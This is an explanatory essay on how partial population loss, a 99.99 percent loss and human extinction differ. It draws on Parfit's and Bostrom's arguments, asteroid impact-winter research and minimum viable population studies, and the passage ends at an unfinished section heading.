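# Sub-Total Catastrophe, 99.99 Percent Population Loss and Extinction: How They Differ

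## Partial loss, near-total loss and extinction

A global catastrophe can kill most of humanity and still leave survivors, whereas human extinction leaves none. Philosophers and disaster researchers disagree about how much these outcomes differ in badness and how easily a near-total loss could lead to extinction. The usual examples of such a catastrophe are an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and the usual measure of its severity is the share of the world's population that dies.

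That share is a poor guide to what remains. The United Nations projects a world population of 8,300,678,395 for 1 July 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The figure comes from *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the current edition of the UN Population Division's estimates. Percentages of that number, rounded, come to this:

| Loss | Deaths | Survivors | Share who survive |
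|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.15 billion | 4.15 billion | 1 in 2 |
| 90% | 7.47 billion | 830 million | 1 in 10 |
| 99% | 8.22 billion | 83 million | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | 8.2998 billion | 830,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.999% | 8.3006 billion | 83,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 8.3007 billion | 0 | none |

Writers who say a 99.99 percent loss would leave 800,000 survivors are rounding the world population to 8 billion. The 30,000 survivors this omits do not affect any of the arguments.

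Between a loss of 99 percent and one of 99.99 percent the death toll rises by about 82 million, roughly 1 percent of humanity, while the number of survivors falls by a factor of a hundred. Losses of 50, 90 and 99 percent are sub-total catastrophes, which leave millions or billions alive. At the mild end of that range, numbers alone would hardly be the problem. The world has four times as many people as it had a century ago, according to an opinion article from a news agency, IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026), so a loss of half would still leave about twice the population of 1926. (The people of 1926 had working farms, railways and governments built to their own scale, though. The survivors would have the wreckage of a much larger economy.)

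### Extinction, existential catastrophe and collapse

Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a wider notion that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives nearly the same definition, except that the extinction now has to be premature, meaning that it happens before humanity gets close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that such a qualifier is needed because humanity will die out at some point, if only in the heat death of the universe, and an ending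 that nobody could have postponed is not a catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision.

Bostrom's 2002 definition depends mainly on the word "permanently". He divides global risks into endurable and terminal ones, and counts a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable. Both would be horrible, but humanity could recover from them. The definition includes no death toll, so a disaster that killed 99 percent of humanity would be endurable if the remaining 83 million rebuilt, and terminal if they never did.

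Collapse means that government and the industrial supply of food, water and power fail worldwide for months or longer. Recovery is the return of industrial technology, and regrowth is the return of population numbers. In principle, either could happen without the other.

Extinction, existential catastrophe and collapse can each occur without the others. If *Homo sapiens* evolved over a very long time into a different species, or used technology to become one, humans would eventually be extinct. Bostrom and Greaves agree that this need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors have what made humans matter (for Greaves, intelligence and a high degree of sentience). An asteroid impact would leave no such successors. A new intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years that the Earth stays habitable, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and even less likely if the disaster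 also killed the great apes. Nor, in his view, is there any guarantee that the new species would have the qualities we value. So for sudden disasters, one can safely treat extinction as an existential catastrophe.

An existential catastrophe is also conceivable without collapse. Bostrom imagines a world government with a religious or ecological doctrine that gains surveillance or mind-control technology capable of defeating every future revolt, then permanently stops technical progress. The power stations keep running and nobody starves. Greaves lists a similar case, a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people live badly.

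Collapse need not end in extinction or in an existential catastrophe. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild civilization even after a complete collapse, perhaps following a global thermonuclear war, and thinks that anyone who predicts otherwise should explain why they would fail. He suggests some possible reasons in a note: the disaster might permanently destroy a resource that recovery needs, the human gene pool might degenerate beyond repair, or someone might have discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down any civilization, and nobody could erase that knowledge. He had already raised the worry about resources more concretely in 2002. Our ancestors industrialized using easily reached coal, oil and ores, much of which we have used up, though records of how the old technology worked would help recovery. Bostrom judged at the time that a future in which people survive but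 never regain their technology was much less probable than extinction.

This is a presumption, not backed by a model of recovery. Greaves takes seriously the possibility that a nuclear war or a pandemic massively reduces the population, the survivors are reduced to subsistence, and advanced technological civilization never re-emerges. Humanity would survive in that case but lose nearly everything it could have become.

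Greaves points out that if an existential catastrophe is an event that actually brings about the loss of most of the future's value, an observer just after a totalitarian takeover cannot know whether one has happened, because the regime may yet fall. The same holds for a disaster that leaves 830,000 survivors in a ruined world, since whether it counts would depend on what their descendants did centuries later. On this definition, the most one can work out in advance is the chance that a given disaster will prove to have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves leans towards a definition based on lost expected value, which people could apply at once, but does not claim to have a conclusive argument for it.

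### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument for distinguishing extinction from even a 99 percent loss comes from Derek Parfit (1984). *Reasons and Persons* compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone can agree that peace is best and the war that kills everyone is worst, but Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He supposes that most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Measured in deaths, they are plainly right, since at today's population the first difference is about 8.2 billion deaths and the second is 83 million. Parfit believes that the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent is "very much greater".

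His reason is how much time may lie ahead. The Earth will stay inhabitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If this possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second (five thousand years out of a billion is about 0.4 seconds of a day). The war that kills everyone would prevent almost all of that history.

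Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all the happy lives that never came about. Others care little about that sum and a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they would point out that the highest achievements of these kinds are probably still to come. Bostrom, who quotes Parfit's passage, gives a rough estimate of the number of lives that would be lost. If a billion people could live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, there would be at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, or more than a million future lives for every person now alive.

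Not everybody accepts that premature extinction would be so bad. As Greaves explains, the claim follows naturally if the goodness of an outcome is the total welfare in it. It is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which hold, roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, because a person who never exists is hard to count as a victim. Views that give far more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness also weaken the claim, and some writers hold that early human extinction would be a gain because of the harm humans do to other animals. Someone persuaded by any of these views may reject Parfit's ranking. The ranking also rests on a factual assumption, which even people who fully share his values may doubt.

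Parfit assumes that the surviving 1 percent recover, but he never says so. He sets "this tiny fraction" of history against "all of the rest", and the contrast works only if the survivors of the war go on to have the rest. Retellings also skip this point. A short account of the argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can, contrasts a war that kills almost everyone in the present generation with one that prevents all future generations, and credits the insight with moving many of them to work on extinction risk. It does not discuss whether the 83 million survivors would have those future generations, or what sort of lives those generations would have.

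Parfit's argument depends on how likely humanity is to recover from a war that kills 99 percent of people. Let V be the value of the long future and q the chance that humanity loses it after such a war. This calculation ignores the risks that peace carries and assumes that a recovered world has as good a future as an undamaged one. The expected loss in going from peace to the war is then q × V, plus 8.2 billion deaths. The expected loss in going from the war to extinction is (1 − q) × V, plus another 83 million deaths. If V is far larger than the death tolls, as Parfit's reasoning requires, the second loss is greater only when q is below one half, and very much greater only when q is small. The second loss is nine times the first at a q of 10 percent, and one and a half times the first at 40 percent. The later dispute over Parfit's assumption is essentially about the size of q.

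### The chain from survival to recovery

One can break q into three parts, one for each way humanity can lose its future after a disaster that leaves survivors. The survivors may die out from hunger, disease or being too few and too scattered, with probability e. If they establish themselves, a second disaster may kill them before they recover, with probability h. If they escape this as well, they may live on indefinitely without regaining industry, with probability u.

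Each probability is conditional on the survivors having got past the earlier dangers. This matters because the same cause affects several of the probabilities. A long, dark winter would kill some survivors and leave the rest with fewer skills and tools. If people survive the winter, that is some evidence that it was mild, and the estimates of h and u should take this into account.

To keep their future the survivors have to get past every danger, and the chance of doing so is the product (1 − e)(1 − h)(1 − u). The chance that the disaster turns out to be an existential catastrophe is whatever is left over:

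**q = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − h)(1 − u)**

Here is an example for a 99.99 percent loss. The numbers are invented, with no evidence behind them: e is 10 percent, h is 5 percent and u is 20 percent. Imagine a thousand such disasters. In 100 of them the survivors die out. That leaves 900, and in 5 percent of these, 45 cases, a second disaster kills everyone before recovery. Of the remaining 855, a fifth never get back to industry, which is 171. The other 684 recover. The chance of existential catastrophe is therefore 316 in 1,000, or 31.6 percent. (Simply adding the three chances would give 35 percent, which is too high, because a people who have already died out cannot also fail to rebuild.)

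With these numbers, 145 of the 316 lost futures involve extinction, and in the other 171 people are still living somewhere. Halving e lowers the share of futures lost to about 28 percent, and halving u lowers it to 23 percent. Asking only whether the survivors would die out would miss more than two thirds of the danger. If a 99.99 percent loss replaced the 99 percent loss in Parfit's comparison, the step from there to extinction would be a little over twice as great as the step from peace. That is enough to support his ranking but is hardly "very much greater".

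The line between h and u is somewhat arbitrary. A people who stay at subsistence for a hundred thousand years will meet further disasters, and their eventual extinction could be counted under either letter. The total is the same as long as it is counted only once. Bostrom argues that the longer the period one considers, the less likely a civilization is to keep collapsing and recovering. It becomes more likely either to reach full technological maturity or to collapse without recovery and perhaps go extinct. If he is right, most populations that survive without recovering will eventually die out. How long that would take is hard to guess, and Bostrom's 2002 paper leaves open whether humans living under stone-age conditions would be any harder to exterminate than other animals.

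In the formula, recovery means only regaining industrial technology, so a rebuilt world under permanent tyranny would count as a recovery, even though Greaves and Bostrom would both class it as an existential catastrophe. To that extent, q is too low. The formula also applies only once a disaster has happened, so the risk that such disasters pose in a given century is q multiplied by the chance that one occurs. For the largest asteroids, that chance is very small.

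## What an asteroid impact would leave behind

An asteroid about 10 km across hits the Earth roughly once every 100 million years, and one of 5 km about once every 30 million, according to the physicist Mark Boslough (*Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known*, 2016). *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* (Dai and Timmermann, 2025) gives an interval of 600,000 to 700,000 years for asteroids of about 1 km. The chance of an impact in an average century is therefore about one in a million for a 10 km asteroid and one in 6,500 for a 1 km asteroid.

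Those averages overstate the present danger, because astronomers have found most of the big asteroids and know where they are going. In November 2015 the catalogue of near-Earth asteroids held 13,392 objects, 878 of them about 1 km or larger (Toon, Bardeen and Garcia, 2016, *Designing global climate and atmospheric chemistry simulations*). By December 2026 it held 43,227 (European Space Agency, 2026, *Newsletter December 2026*), and most of the additions are small. A Russian institute of solar-terrestrial physics said in June 2026 that finds of large asteroids had practically stopped and that nothing threatens the Earth for the next 100 years (Jin, 2026, *Открытия больших астероидов практически прекратились*). That is a little too strong, because Boslough wrote in 2016 that some asteroids big enough to kill billions of people were still undiscovered, and NASA (2026) is still building NEO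 Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the rest.

Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids above 10 km. A formula for the number of asteroids of each size predicts five that large, and four are known, according to Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*. Comets are still a risk because they can arrive from far beyond the planets with little notice. Robert Walker, who blogs as robertinventor (2016), makes a very rough guess in *Why Resilient Humans Would Survive Giant Asteroid Impact* that the chance of a giant comet impact is one in 100 million per century. An impact is therefore an unlikely way to lose most of humanity, but researchers can check their models of one against the geological record.

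### Heat and fire

The record of what a large asteroid impact leaves behind comes mainly from the Chicxulub impact 66 million years ago, when an asteroid 10 km across or slightly larger struck what is now the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico. About three quarters of all species died out. Toon and colleagues put the energy at 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, or 68 million megatons of TNT. Energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so a 1 km asteroid of the same density and speed would carry a thousandth as much, or 68,000 megatons. That is more than ten times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

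A 10 km asteroid vaporises on impact, along with the rock beneath it. The vapour shoots up above the atmosphere and condenses into droplets about a quarter of a millimetre across, which fall back over most of the planet. Toon and colleagues think that the falling debris heated the upper air to between 1,000 and 2,000 kelvin, and that the hot air radiated heat onto the ground.

Scientists have long disputed whether this set the world's forests alight. The planetary scientist Brandon Johnson and colleagues calculated in 2026 that a layer of very fine dust would have trapped the heat and made it 3.5 times as intense at the surface. That would be enough to ignite forests and kill unsheltered animals within an hour or two, according to the American Geophysical Union's release *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs’ world on fire* (2026). The palaeontologist Alfio Chiarenza, who took no part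 in the study, cautions that nobody has yet found a record of fires all over the world. The best evidence comes from North America, fairly close to the crater.

How far the fires would spread may be the most important open question for people about a 10 km impact. If Johnson is right, most of the victims would die on the first day, and the fires would also destroy many of the granaries and warehouses that survivors would need. If the fires stayed within a few thousand kilometres of the crater, billions of people would survive the first day with their towns intact, and most deaths would come from hunger. Even in the worse case, some places would be largely spared, and Toon and colleagues mention regions under heavy cloud and regions where few droplets came down.

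A 1 km asteroid would dig a crater about 15 km wide, according to Live Science's *Medium-Size Asteroid Strike Could Unleash a Mini Ice Age*. Toon and colleagues assume it would burn about 41,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Switzerland. It would not heat the whole sky.

### Impact winter

An impact winter follows the fires, with years of darkness and cold under dust, soot and sulphur. These do the most damage in the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash them out. Researchers have often simulated only one of the three at a time.

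The US National Center for Atmospheric Research's *Dino-killing asteroid could have thrust Earth into two years of darkness* (2017) describes a simulation in which Charles Bardeen and colleagues added 15 billion tonnes of soot, the best estimate from the rock record, to a computer model of the modern Earth. Sunlight heated the soot and lifted it until it covered the globe, and at first the days were about as dark as a moonlit night. Using the modern Earth was a weakness in a study of dinosaurs, but it suits this report. The simulation left out sulphur.

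Cem Berk Senel and colleagues simulated the dust, or finely crushed rock, from the crater, according to the Institute of Natural Sciences' *Dust played a major role in dinosaur demise*. Brugger and colleagues studied sulphur in *Baby, it's cold outside* (2017), using a combined model of the air and ocean. Two other studies modelled smaller asteroids. Bardeen, Garcia and colleagues modelled one 1 km across in *Climatic Effects of Medium-Sized Asteroid Impacts on Land* (2015), and Dai and Timmermann modelled one about 500 m across, the size of Bennu, which has a 1-in-2,700 chance of hitting the Earth in 2182.

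| Impact | Ingredient | Sunlight | Largest cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m, on land (Dai and Timmermann) | Dust | 28% less | 4 °C worldwide | Within 1 °C of normal after two years |
| 1 km, on land (Bardeen and colleagues) | Dust and soot | Up to 70% less | 8.5 °C worldwide | Dust for about 3 years, soot for about 10 |
| 10 km (NCAR) | Soot | No photosynthesis for over 18 months | 28 °C on land, 11 °C at sea | Soot for several years, then gone within months |
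| Chicxulub (Institute of Natural Sciences) | Dust | No photosynthesis for almost two years | Up to 15 °C | Dust for up to 15 years |
| Chicxulub (*Baby, it's cold outside*) | Sulphur | Haze reflects it into space | At least 26 °C worldwide | 3 to 16 years below freezing, over 30 years to recover |

A 1 km asteroid striking land could cool the world by more than the last ice age did, though for years rather than millennia. In the climate model used in *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth*, the ice-age world was about 7 °C colder than the pre-industrial one. In the 1 km scenario, the impact also halves rainfall and destroys 55 percent of the ozone layer, exposing the tropics to intense ultraviolet light for several years. This scenario is pessimistic because it assumes the asteroid hits an area with plenty to burn. An impact in a desert would raise little soot, and earlier work on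 a 1 km impact in the ocean found serious ozone loss but little change in temperature or rainfall.

The severity of the Chicxulub impact remains uncertain. Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, used sulphur deposited at five North American sites to estimate a total release of about 67 billion tonnes, a fifth of the figure most researchers had trusted. They expect a milder impact winter as a result, but how much milder is hard to say because climate models disagree widely. They list two models that used the same 1998 sulphur estimate, which is not far above the new one. One simulated cooling of 2 to 8 °C, and the other, by Brugger and colleagues, simulated cooling of 27 to 30 °C.

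The effects also depend on where the asteroid hits. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* traces the soot to oil and other hydrocarbons in the rock that the asteroid hit, and estimates that a Chicxulub-sized impact at a random spot had only about a 13 percent chance of causing a mass extinction. Its simulations used much less soot than NCAR's, but the largest amount, 2,600 million tonnes, still cooled the world by 8 to 11 °C and cut rainfall on land by 75 to 85 percent.

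The impact winter should end. The Snowball Earth simulations tested whether a Chicxulub-scale release of sulphur could freeze the oceans to the equator, after which the ice would reflect so much sunlight that the planet would stay frozen. The oceans froze this way when the model started from an ice-age climate but not when it started from the pre-industrial one, and today's climate is warmer still.

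Harvests would fail long before temperatures return to normal. Even after the 500 m impact, plant growth on land falls by up to 36 percent. It stays low in the Northern Hemisphere for nearly four years, while parts of the south gain slightly. A 1 km impact on land would halve rainfall and cut sunlight to less than a third of its usual level, so most of the first year's grain would probably fail. If NCAR's figures for a 10 km impact are right, no crop would grow anywhere for well over a year, and northern farmers might wait a decade to grow crops again.

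### Who could live through it

How many people survive a winter without harvests depends first on stored food. In recent years the world's grain stores have held about 850 million tonnes just before the new harvest, and in most months they hold more. A person can live on about 0.6 kg of grain a day, so 8.3 billion people would need about 5 million tonnes a day, and 850 million tonnes would last about 170 days.

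If everyone shared the stored grain equally, nearly everyone would starve in the first year. If it went only to as many people as it could sustain, it would feed about 1.9 billion for two years, 780 million for five years, or 390 million for ten, which are losses of roughly 77, 91 and 95 percent. This crude estimate leaves out livestock and tinned food, as well as fire, rot, theft and fighting. It also ignores transport, although China holds about half of the grain and shipping it would take fuel and crews. But it suggests that if the impact left the stores intact, hunger alone would cause a loss nearer to 90 percent than to 99.99. For hunger to leave only 830,000 survivors, nearly all the stores would have to burn or go to waste. Those survivors would need less than a million tonnes of grain for five years, about a thousandth of the total, and anything beyond that would give them more time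 to learn to farm.

Fishing would help a small population much more than a large one. Boats land roughly 90 million tonnes of wild fish a year, which is 30 grams a day for each person alive now but 3 kg a day for each of 83 million people. The catch would not last, because plankton need light, and NCAR expects that their loss ruined much of the ocean food chain after Chicxulub. For some months, survivors could still catch the fish that were already there. After the 500 m impact, plankton growth drops by only a quarter and largely recovers within five months.

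Some foods need no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on dead wood, which would be plentiful, and cattle can digest plant matter that people cannot. Salotti lists more ambitious methods: bacteria that live on hydrogen, other bacteria that make acetic acid with electricity, and purely chemical synthesis of sugar or glycerol. These industrial methods need factories and power, so they suit a country that keeps its grid running, but a village without electricity could not use them.

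The best places to survive would probably be coasts and islands in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. In NCAR's simulation, the sea cools by 11 °C on average and the land by 28 °C, so a tropical island that normally averages 26 °C might stay well above freezing while the continental interiors were far below it. Dust simulations also support this. *Fine silicate dust from Chicxulub crater excavation shuts down photosynthesis* (Claeys, Senel and colleagues, 2024) found that photosynthesis first returned to its old level in the southern summer, about 1.7 years after the impact. Islands are also hard for hungry people to reach, but most of them import fuel and fertilizer, and many import food.

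A mine, a metro tunnel or a deep cellar away from burning buildings would need to protect people from the heat for only hours or days. In the winter that followed, a shelter would help only as long as its food lasted.

Death tolls for smaller asteroids are just as uncertain. Boslough describes a 1994 risk assessment in which Clark Chapman and David Morrison placed the threshold for global catastrophe at a diameter of 1.5 to 3 km. Boslough calls this threshold poorly known and fuzzy. To make the calculation possible, Chapman and Morrison assumed that an impact above it would kill a quarter of the world's people. That would be about 2 billion today, well short of a 50 percent loss.

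### How large an asteroid would have to be to kill everyone

Salotti, of the University of Bordeaux, thinks that a 10 km asteroid would leave some places on Earth safe, so he assesses extinction using one 100 km across, with a density of 2,000 kg per cubic metre and a speed of 30 km per second. Its energy is 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules, about 1,700 times the energy of the Chicxulub impact. Earlier researchers had calculated that this much energy would surround the planet with hot rock vapour, boil off the top 200 metres of the oceans and kill everything on the surface, and that centuries of cold would follow.

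Salotti chose a 100 km asteroid as a reference because it would leave no natural refuge, even under the sea. He did not look for the smallest size that would kill everyone, so a smaller asteroid may be enough. For example, he does not consider whether anyone would survive a 30 km asteroid, which would have 27 times the energy of the 10 km Chicxulub asteroid.

Salotti estimates the frequency of impacts by 100 km asteroids in several ways. Counts of craters on the Moon suggest a chance of 3 to 37 percent in the next billion years, and an extrapolation from near-Earth asteroids gives about 3 percent. The chance in the next century is far lower than it would be if that risk were spread evenly over time, because no near-Earth asteroid is close to 100 km across and an asteroid's orbit usually takes millions of years to shift enough to cross Earth's. Salotti puts an upper limit of 7 in a trillion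 on the risk from Centaurs, the bodies that orbit among the outer planets.

Salotti estimates that about 1.5 giant comets are on orbits that cross the Earth's. Each returns about every 165,000 years and has a 2.4-in-a-billion chance of hitting us on each pass. The chance of an impact per century is therefore 1.5 × (100 ÷ 165,000) × 2.4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, or about 2 in a trillion. Salotti warns that his estimates may be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, but they would still be tiny.

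Salotti's conclusion about extinction depends on warning time. Astronomers would see a giant asteroid coming centuries ahead, and he assumes humanity would use the time to build a self-sufficient settlement on Mars. Deflecting an asteroid that size would probably fail. He had earlier put the minimum number of settlers at 110, a figure the paper's reviewers doubted, and nobody has yet kept even a small colony alive on Mars. The assumption that a settlement would be built hardly matters for the next century, because the impact is so improbable, but over hundreds of millions of years his conclusion depends entirely on it.

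A comet would give less than six years' notice. People would have to shelter in old mines, tunnels and perhaps chambers under the Antarctic ice, with geothermal power and probably several thousand inhabitants in each large shelter. They would have to stay inside for at least decades, make their own spare parts, recycle their water and avoid fighting. Salotti thinks extinction would then be likely but not certain, because many different failures could each wipe out a shelter.

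### The argument from surviving animals

Walker says humans would certainly survive a 10 km impact. The usual argument is that mammals, birds, turtles and crocodiles survived the Chicxulub impact without tools, supplies or warning, and that humans are far more capable than any of them.

The animals that survived were not a fair sample, and humans, judged purely as animals, are more like those that died out. On land, hardly anything heavier than about 25 kg survived, apart from some crocodiles and their relatives. A human adult weighs at least twice that and, at rest, burns roughly 120 times as much energy as a 100-gram mammal. Small mammals could hide in burrows and eat insects, seeds and roots. A crocodile can shelter from heat in water and go for months without food.

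In a simulation of the food web at Hell Creek, a fossil site in the northern United States, 650 to 700 days of darkness wiped out 65 to 81 percent of the species, according to Live Science's *Darkness caused by dino-killing asteroid snuffed out life on Earth*.

The survivors show that conditions stayed tolerable somewhere. There was air to breathe and water to drink, and small warm-blooded animals could bear the cold. An animal with several years of stored food could have lived there, and humans can store that much. Five years of grain for one person weighs about 1.1 tonnes and fills 1.5 cubic metres. Humans can also make fire and clothing, sail to a warmer coast, and save seed for planting because they know the sunlight will return.

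The case for survival therefore rests on stored food and planning, and the animals add little to it. It is still a good case, because for nobody to survive a 10 km impact, almost every food store on every continent would have to burn, rot or feed people who then died anyway. But we can't call survival certain while the size of the first day's fires is disputed and nobody knows how much food would be lost in fights over it.

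### The same death toll from an impact, a nuclear war and a pandemic

A pandemic that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave 83 million people with the houses, machines and fields of 8.3 billion, and with grain stores equal to 47 years of eating, most of which would spoil first. An impact with the same death toll would have done its killing by burning, darkening and freezing those very things. Equal tolls therefore leave unequal prospects. Both the chance that the survivors die out and the chance that they never regain industry should be higher after the impact. (A pandemic has a danger of its own, which is that the disease may still be around to infect the survivors.)

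Nuclear war is somewhere in between. It would destroy cities and industry where they are densest, and much of the Southern Hemisphere might escape direct damage. Bardeen expects a war to produce far less soot than Chicxulub but similar changes to the climate, with "potentially devastating effects". A common worst-case estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is 150 million tonnes of soot, a hundredth of NCAR's figure for the asteroid.

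| | 10 km impact | Nuclear war | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Deaths from heat and fire within hours, then from hunger and cold for years | Deaths from blast, fire and fallout, then from hunger, including in countries outside the war | Deaths from disease over months or years; remote communities may escape |
| Buildings | Gone near the crater, burnt wherever the fires spread | Gone in target cities, mostly intact elsewhere | Intact, but decaying without upkeep |
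| Machines | Burnt with the buildings; the rest idle without power or fuel | Heavy losses in industrial centres, many intact elsewhere | Intact, but idle without operators |
| Farmland | Burnt in places, then dark and frozen for years | Fallout in places, short or failed seasons for years | Intact, but overgrown |
| Climate | Extreme cooling, with recovery over years to decades | The same kind of cooling, but weaker and shorter | Little change |

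## Whether 800,000 scattered survivors would die out

The 800,000 survivors of a 99.99 percent loss would more likely live in bands and villages scattered over several continents, many of them out of touch with the rest, than together in one city. Nobody would expect a city of that size to die out because it had too few people, but a band of fifty is fragile in ways that a city is not. Conservation biologists have studied this fragility in rare animals for decades, mainly by using the minimum viable population, which is the smallest population with a good chance of lasting a stated length of time.

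A small group faces inbreeding, chance swings in births and deaths, and bad years. Inbreeding does harm because everyone carries a few damaging gene variants that have no effect unless a child inherits the same one from both parents, which happens much more often when the parents are related. One unlucky run, such as two deaths in childbirth and a string of sons, can leave a group of twenty with too few mothers, but in a group of 20,000 such accidents cancel out. A drought or an epidemic strikes the whole group at once, so extra members protect less against bad years than against chance swings.

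Traill, Brook and colleagues (2010), in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*, describe two more dangers. When numbers are low, individuals may struggle to find mates or helpers, and births fall further, which biologists call an Allee effect. Over many generations a small population also loses the genetic variety it would need to adapt to change, though that would hardly matter in the first century after a disaster.

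### Why the estimates run from a hundred to several thousand

Some estimates come from genetics and use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one does. The fraction lost in each generation is 1 divided by twice the effective size, so a population of effective size 50 loses 1 percent and one of 500 loses 0.1 percent. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin judged an effective size of 50 enough to avoid inbreeding and 500 enough for new mutations to replace the lost variety.

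The effective size of a population is usually about a tenth of its head count, because numbers fluctuate and some individuals have many offspring while others have none. Traill and colleagues therefore convert Franklin's estimate of the necessary effective size, 500, into 5,000 adults. Other geneticists have put the necessary effective size at 5,000, which would mean 50,000 adults.

Other estimates come from simulation. A researcher simulates a population many times, drawing births, deaths and disasters at random, and looks for the smallest starting number that nearly always lasts. Medians across many species range from about 1,300 to about 5,800, depending partly on which dangers the simulation includes. Requiring a 90 percent chance of survival instead of 50 percent can raise the median by up to 10,000 individuals, and extending the period from ten years to a thousand adds many thousands.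 Mark Shaffer, who introduced the concept in 1981, wanted a 99 percent chance over 1,000 years and admitted that his choice was arbitrary.

Traill and colleagues conclude that a population of any species needs at least 5,000 adults. The main critics of that figure, Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011), re-examined the data behind it in *Minimum viable populations*. One data set covered 1,198 populations, of which 561 were shrinking. A steadily declining population needs enormous numbers to last, so these cases inflated the result. The median estimate fell from 1,181 to 355 when the critics kept only roughly stable populations, and to 280 when they also dropped some implausibly large values.

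Estimates for a single species varied just as widely. Nine estimates for the grizzly bear ranged from 395 to 44,259, and those for the mountain gorilla from 630 to 11,919. Flather and colleagues also point out that the passenger pigeon died out even though it once numbered 3 to 5 billion.

The two sides partly agree. In *Minimum viable population*, Brook and Bradshaw (2011) replied for the group that had proposed 5,000 and agreed that no magic number exists. Flather and colleagues suspect that long-term persistence takes several populations totalling thousands of individuals. A population of thousands is therefore a sensible goal for conserving a species for centuries, but the data don't show that a smaller one is doomed. *Living on the edge*, a 2019 model of Neanderthal extinction, nonetheless counts a population as extinct once it falls below 5,000. By this rule, humanity would count as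 extinct if a disaster left 800 isolated groups of 1,000 people.

Three simulations that use the birth and death rates of hunter-gatherers are more relevant.

White (2017), in *A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations*, simulated individual people who marry, have children and die, week by week. Populations of about 150 were largely safe from chance swings over 400 years. Anthropologists had long favoured a minimum of 500, partly because Australian hunter-gatherer tribes averaged about that many people, but White found no support for it. However, the simulation makes survival easier for small groups because it contains no droughts or epidemics, ignores distance, and lowers everyone's risk of death whenever the population falls below its target size.

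In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues simulated groups of 50 to 5,000 over 10,000 years. Inbreeding combined with chance threatened only the groups of 50.

In *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues (2019) estimated how many people must have settled Sahul, the landmass that once joined Australia, Tasmania and New Guinea. They allowed for catastrophes and variable conditions, and counted a population as lost once it fell below 50 people. They found that 1,300 to 1,550 founders were needed to keep the risk of loss to about one in ten over 100 generations, or roughly 2,800 years.

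| Simulation | Size that is fairly safe | Time span | Dangers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | About 150 people | 400 years | Chance swings |
| Vaesen and colleagues | Somewhere between 50 and 100 | 10,000 years | Chance swings and inbreeding |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | 1,300 to 1,550 | About 2,800 years | Chance swings, variable conditions and catastrophes, with inbreeding only indirectly |

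Most of the difference between the smallest and the largest figure comes from bad years. Bradshaw and colleagues also found that ten founding parties of about 130 people, landing 70 years apart, faced about the same risk of dying out as 1,300 people landing at once. This suggests that small groups of scattered survivors that join up once in a lifetime may do nearly as well as a single large group.

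### How often chance alone ends a group

A standard result from probability theory shows how quickly the danger from chance alone shrinks with numbers. Suppose that each woman in a group bears daughters at a rate of b per year and dies at a rate of d per year. Let x be the chance that one woman's female line eventually dies out. Either she dies before she has a daughter, with probability d/(b + d), and the line ends, or she has a daughter first, with probability b/(b + d), and then two lines must die out, which has a chance of x². This gives

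**x = d/(b + d) + x² · b/(b + d)**

The equation has two solutions, 1 and d/b. When births outpace deaths, the smaller one, d/b, applies. A group with N women dies out only if all N lines fail, so the chance is (d/b)<sup>N</sup>.

A group with 35 daughters born and 33 deaths a year per thousand women grows by 0.2 percent a year, about half the rate in the simulation by Bradshaw and colleagues. If it starts with 10 women (about 20 people), its probability of dying out is 56 percent. The probability falls to 5 percent with 50 women, 0.3 percent with 100, and about one in 2.4 million with 250. Random variation in births and deaths alone therefore rarely ends a group of several hundred people.

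The formula leaves out bad years and assumes that every woman finds a partner. If births do not stay ahead of deaths, d/b is 1 or more and the group is certain to die out eventually, however large it is. In simulations by the anthropologist John Moore, which White describes, colonising groups of 4 to 60 people always died out when fertility was low. When fertility was high, even groups of ten often grew quickly if they survived their first crisis.

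Vaesen and colleagues simulated a group of 1,000 people with an average gap of three years between births. When an Allee effect lengthened the gap to four years, the group died out within 10,000 years in every run. Gaps of four years are common among living hunter-gatherers. Hungry and sick survivors might well have children that far apart, and more of the children would die. However, the simulation keeps conditions the same throughout, and 10,000 years is a long time in which real survivors could recover.

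### Small founding populations in the human past

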